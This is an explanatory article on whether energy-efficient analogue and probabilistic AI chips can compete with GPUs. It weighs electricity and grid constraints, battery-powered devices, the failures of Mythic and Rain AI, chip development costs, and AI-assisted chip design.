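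These figures leave out the savings from a smaller building, since a computer that uses less power needs fewer transformers and less cooling. If the building costs $12 million per megawatt, Epoch AI's method for spreading that cost over the building's life gives about $1.6 million a year, some 18% of the total. If new chips removed the need for both the electricity and the building, the operator would save about a quarter of the total.

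Higher electricity prices make a modest difference. Analysts at the broker Bernstein, cited in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, estimate that a gigawatt site running continuously at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour would use $1.3 billion of electricity a year. Using that figure in Epoch AI's model raises electricity's share of costs to 14%.

Going by Bernstein's other figures, operators could save more on chips than on power. The factories that make the processors receive only about $1.1 billion for each gigawatt of Nvidia's GB200 systems, or 2.5–3% of what the data centre costs to build. Much of the rest is profit for the companies that design and sell the equipment. If operators bought custom chips from suppliers with profit margins of around 50%, the same money would pay for nearly 19% more racks, which would be worth more than free electricity.

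Stacked-flash arrays would need 17 to 35 times as much silicon as GPUs of the same peak speed. If silicon made on an older process cost a quarter as much per square millimetre as GPU silicon, arrays matching the peak speed of a gigawatt's worth of GPUs would cost roughly $5 billion to $10 billion to make. That is far more than the GPU silicon costs, but well below the price of the finished servers. An analogue company with thin margins could therefore undercut Nvidia, though Nvidia would have plenty of room to cut its own prices in response.

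### When operators can't get the power

Energy efficiency matters more when an operator has the money for more chips but no electricity to run them. Suppose a site has a fixed 100-megawatt grid connection. Chips that were ten times as efficient, and cost the same per unit of computing, would let the owner run ten times as much computing there. The owner would pay about ten times as much for hardware, so each calculation would cost only a little less than before. But getting that much computing from the old chips might mean waiting years for a larger connection.

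American data centres face such waits. Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, argues that the United States has enough energy and that the delay comes from connecting new sites and power plants to the grid. Grid operators have to study how each new connection would change the flow of power, and they take applicants in order. The median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that "every data center in the future will be power-limited", and Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta would build bigger clusters if it could get the energy.

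More recent reports support this. In *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Kathryn Burke, who leads the US specialty energy and power business at the insurance firm Marsh, says that 50–60% of data-centre projects will take longer than the one or two years their developers hope for. Utilities are also asking developers for more money upfront, in case a project falls through. Some sites may have to accept a connection that the utility can interrupt when the grid is strained.

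Operators can get round the grid without new kinds of chip. Saxena (2026) reports in *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink* that some are turning to on-site generation. xAI brought 140 megawatts online in 122 days by installing gas turbines, according to Ostrovsky (2026) in *What you need to know about AI energy use*. Even if such power cost three times Epoch AI's assumed price, it would add only about 14% to the yearly cost of a site. Ostrovsky expects that operators who can afford the chips can probably afford the power. However, nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, spiked in nearby neighbourhoods after xAI installed turbines in Memphis.

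Data centres could also free grid capacity by using power more flexibly. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the American grid could accommodate another 76 gigawatts if data centres cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, or about 22 hours' worth, by partly shutting down when demand peaks. Operators haven't done this widely because stopping and restarting large training runs is technically difficult.

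So far the shortage has not stopped the largest builders. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the biggest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. The record for power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing has doubled every seven. These rates imply that computing per watt at the largest sites grows about 43% a year, close to the 40% a year by which digital chips have been improving.

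An efficient new processor would also reduce only part of a data centre's power demand. Ostrovsky writes that the chips receive less than half of the power an AI data centre uses, and that cooling takes a significant share of the rest. Chips that produced less heat would need less cooling, but Epoch AI's cost model allows only 0.14 watts for cooling and other building overheads per watt of equipment. On that figure, most of the power that doesn't reach the chips goes to memory, networking and other parts inside the racks, so an analogue chip would have to replace some of these too to save much of it.

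### Robots, phones and cameras

DCVC, the venture capital firm that led Mythic's latest funding round, argues in *Mythic raises $125M to break through AI's power wall* that in a battery-powered machine, power consumption matters far more than the price of electricity. Its example is a drone that has to fly three times as long while still running AI.

How much a better chip could extend running time depends on what else drains the battery. If computing takes a fraction *f* of the power, eliminating that use entirely multiplies the running time by 1/(1 − *f*). Tripling the time therefore requires computing to take at least two-thirds of the power. A drone that needs 150 watts to hover and 30 watts to compute would run only 20% longer even if computing used no power.

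Walking robots could gain more, because they may need to run a large model. The robot in the earlier example, with its own trillion-weight model, needs about 280 watts with GPU memory and 5 with stacked flash. If its body uses 300 watts and its battery holds 2 kilowatt-hours, the battery would last about 3.4 hours with GPU memory and 6.6 hours with stacked flash. These times leave out attention. The robot could instead save its battery by sending its sensor data to a data centre and receiving instructions by radio, but it would then depend on a fast and reliable connection.

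A phone's computing is limited by its battery and by the heat a hand can tolerate. A language model with 8 billion weights, stored at 4 bits each, would use about 4.5 watts to fetch all its weights 20 times a second, at the energy measured for the H200's memory. That would drain a 15-watt-hour phone battery in a little over three hours. Doing the arithmetic in stacked analogue flash would use less than a tenth of a watt.

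The difficulty is storing the weights. Peddie (2026), in *TetraMem 12nm analog chip*, reports that the start-up TetraMem has sent the design of its MLX300 chip to the factory. The chip stores up to 64 million 4-bit weights in resistive memory, so the model above would need 125 of them. TetraMem intends it for sound, vision and small language models, and is targeting 50–80 trillion operations per joule. At 4 bits, that is about two to three times the peak rating of AMD's MI455X. The company's earlier 22-nanometre chip has passed its tests in silicon.

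Cameras need even less power. Mythic, an older analogue company, plans to bond a computing chip under an image sensor to improve low-light pictures. According to an EE Times article excerpted in Image Sensors World's *Mythic image sensor* (2026), the pair will use less than 1 watt. Analogue chips look most practical in products like these, where the networks are small and don't change much. General AI in a robot would need thousands of times more weights on board.

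### Chasing a moving target

Digital computing capacity is growing quickly while the new chips are in development. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI says they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips reach customers.

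One way to judge a saving is by how long ordinary growth would take to provide the same increase in computing. At 2.5-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes about two and a half years and a thousandfold increase about seven and a half. The capacity to run AI agents, which depends on memory and links between chips as well as arithmetic, is growing faster, by 4.6-fold in a year according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The last column of the table below shows how much of a saving measured against today's digital chips would remain after five years if digital chips kept improving by 40% a year.

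| Saving against today's chips | Equivalent growth in chip sales | Equivalent growth in capacity for agents | Advantage left after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.5 years | 1.5 years | 1.9-fold |
| 100-fold | 5 years | 3 years | 19-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 7.5 years | 4.5 years | 186-fold |

Extropic estimates a tenfold energy saving for its hybrid image generator. That advantage would nearly disappear if the chip took five years to arrive, whereas a thousandfold saving would still be very large after the same delay.

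The comparison with growth in sales makes digital chips look better than they should, however, because growth in sales takes money and power while an efficiency gain saves both. The comparison also assumes that the growth can continue. If sales grew a thousandfold in seven and a half years and digital chips became 40% more efficient each year, the power needed by each year's new chips would rise about 80-fold. Even if this year's new chips drew only 10 gigawatts, those sold in the final year would need 800 gigawatts. All of American industry used an average of 120 gigawatts in 2025.

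Growth in digital computing will therefore have to slow well before then, or efficiency will have to improve faster than it has. Ostrovsky projects that American AI data centres could demand 100 gigawatts by 2030 if current trends hold. Energy is a small cost today, but it could become a hard limit in the 2030s, about when the more ambitious analogue and probabilistic chips might be ready.

Money may run out before energy does. Epoch AI reports that spending on AI data centres, hardware and networking doubled to 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, and that the capital spending of five of the largest technology companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Chips that saved energy but cost as much as GPUs would do little to reduce that spending.

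### What happened to Mythic and Rain AI

Earlier companies have promised large savings too. Mythic, founded in 2012, stores weights in flash memory cells and does the arithmetic in the same cells. *Mythic strapped for cash* (Manners, 2022) reports that the company had raised $165.2 million and apparently run out of cash by November 2022. Ty Garibay, its vice president of engineering, wrote that it "ran out of runway with the investors before we could get to revenue".

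Mythic changed its strategy and leadership. SiliconANGLE's *Compute-in-memory chip startup Mythic raises $125M round* (2025) reported that Honda and SoftBank's Korean arm were among the new investors. Mythic (2025) announced at the time that its architecture was 100 times as energy-efficient as the best GPUs. Three months later Microchip (2026), which supplies the flash cells for Mythic's next chips, called "up to 100 times" a target and gave an efficiency of 120 trillion operations per joule.

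Those two numbers are consistent only if the GPU performs 1.2 trillion operations per joule, slightly below the H100's rating at 16 bits. Compared with the 8-bit peak ratings of the 2026 chips, 120 trillion operations per joule would be about 16 times Rubin's efficiency and 10 times the MI455X's. That would still be a substantial gain if a finished chip achieved it on a real model. In June 2026 Mythic bought the German company videantis. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, lists cars, robots, industry, defence and data centres as the markets Mythic hopes to reach faster as a result.

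Rain AI, founded in 2017, did not recover. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, invested in it in 2018, and in 2019 OpenAI signed a non-binding letter of intent to buy $51 million of its chips. The Decoder's *OpenAI to buy neuromorphic AI chips for $51 million* reported that the brain-inspired chips would supposedly be 10,000 times as energy-efficient as GPUs for training, and that the first hardware could reach customers in October 2024.

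OpenAI never bought any of Rain's chips. The purchase depended on a successful pilot, according to The Information's *OpenAI Acquired Patents from Altman-Backed AI Chip Startup Following Failed Acquisition* (2026). Rain struggled to raise money, failed to find a buyer, and laid off nearly all its staff in June 2025. OpenAI bought some of Rain's patents a few months later.

The two failures show that an interested customer and a large claimed saving weren't enough. They don't show that the physics was wrong, since chip start-ups of every kind run out of money. Both companies also took many years to reach a product, while the GPUs they meant to beat kept improving. Investors are still interested. Peddie, in *AI processor start-ups, the money continues to flow in*, counted more than 100 private companies making AI processors of all kinds, with $28 billion invested.

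### Getting a new chip into production

Start-ups run out of money because modern chips cost so much to develop. Fortune (2026) puts the cost of developing an advanced AI chip at more than $500 million before any ship, and a small design mistake can mean repeating expensive work. Unconventional AI's first funding round, one of the largest of its kind, raised $475 million. Analogue companies can spend less by using older manufacturing processes, as TetraMem does, and they lose little by doing so because analogue circuits gain little from smaller transistors.

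Using older manufacturing processes might also let analogue chips avoid the worst shortages. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, rather than the processors themselves, held back AI chip production in 2025. An analogue chip that didn't need high-bandwidth memory could add to the world's computing supply without taking parts away from GPUs, and that might be worth more than the electricity it saved.

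A newcomer would also have to produce chips in large volumes. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's tensor processing units in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million H100s. Mythic's first-generation chip performed 25 trillion operations a second, so it would take about 80 of them to match one H100 at 8 bits, and about 160 million to match that quarter's shipments. Mythic never meant the chip for data centres, but the comparison gives an idea of how much computing power a newcomer would have to supply.

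If a newcomer did solve its manufacturing problems, rapid growth in sales of AI computing would help it spread. When sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the latest year's chips make up 60% of all the computing ever sold. If operators chose the new chip for their next purchases, most of the world's AI computing could be running on it within about a year, without anyone scrapping their GPUs.

### AI as a chip designer

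AI may shorten these schedules. When Unconventional AI raised its money in December 2025, it expected to spend three years on research and five on reaching a product, according to Naveen Rao (Nellis, 2026, *Unconventional AI buys Israeli chip startup NeuReality to speed product development*). By October 2026 it had developed one test chip and nearly finished a second. Rao credited AI tools and said that "things have gone a lot faster than anticipated". The company now needed people who knew how to turn a design into a product, so it bought NeuReality, which had already developed several AI chips. About 40 NeuReality employees will join it.

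Rao's account is encouraging about the speed of research, but it gives no energy measurements, and a test chip is usually far smaller than a product. Rain AI got as far as a planned pilot, and Mythic had working chips when it ran out of money, so the hardest work may still be to come.

The same tools also help digital designers. Architect Labs says its AI system designed a digital accelerator called Redwood in under two weeks, including the circuit description, tests, drivers and the software that runs on it. Peddie (2026) reports in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* that a version called Redwood Nano already runs transformers on a reprogrammable chip, though he calls the project "a prototype and a projection". Normal Computing, which builds thermodynamic chips, also sells AI software for chip design. Its chief executive, Faris Sbahi, told Fortune that more than half of the ten largest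 semiconductor companies by revenue use it, so the company is helping to speed up development of the digital chips that its own hardware would have to beat.

Digital design may gain more from AI than analogue design. An AI system can test a digital circuit in simulation and expect the manufactured chip to behave the same way, and it can try the design on a reprogrammable chip the same day. Analogue chips can behave differently from their simulations, so designers have to test real silicon, and each new batch takes months to make. AI can shorten the design work between batches but can't do much about the time in the factory.

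On the other hand, analogue companies have more to catch up on. They lack the decades of software that make GPUs easy to use, but writing drivers and compilers is the kind of work AI already does well. An AI system that could redesign a language model to suit an unfamiliar chip would remove one of the GPU's main advantages. Analogue companies also have more easy improvements left to make than digital designers do.

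A new chip's advantage when it arrives depends on whether AI speeds up its development more than it speeds up improvements in digital chips. Suppose the new chip would be ten times as efficient as today's digital chips, which improve by 40% a year. After five years of development, its advantage would be less than twofold. If AI cut development to two years, the advantage would be about fivefold. But if AI also helped digital chips double in efficiency every year, it would be only two and a half times.
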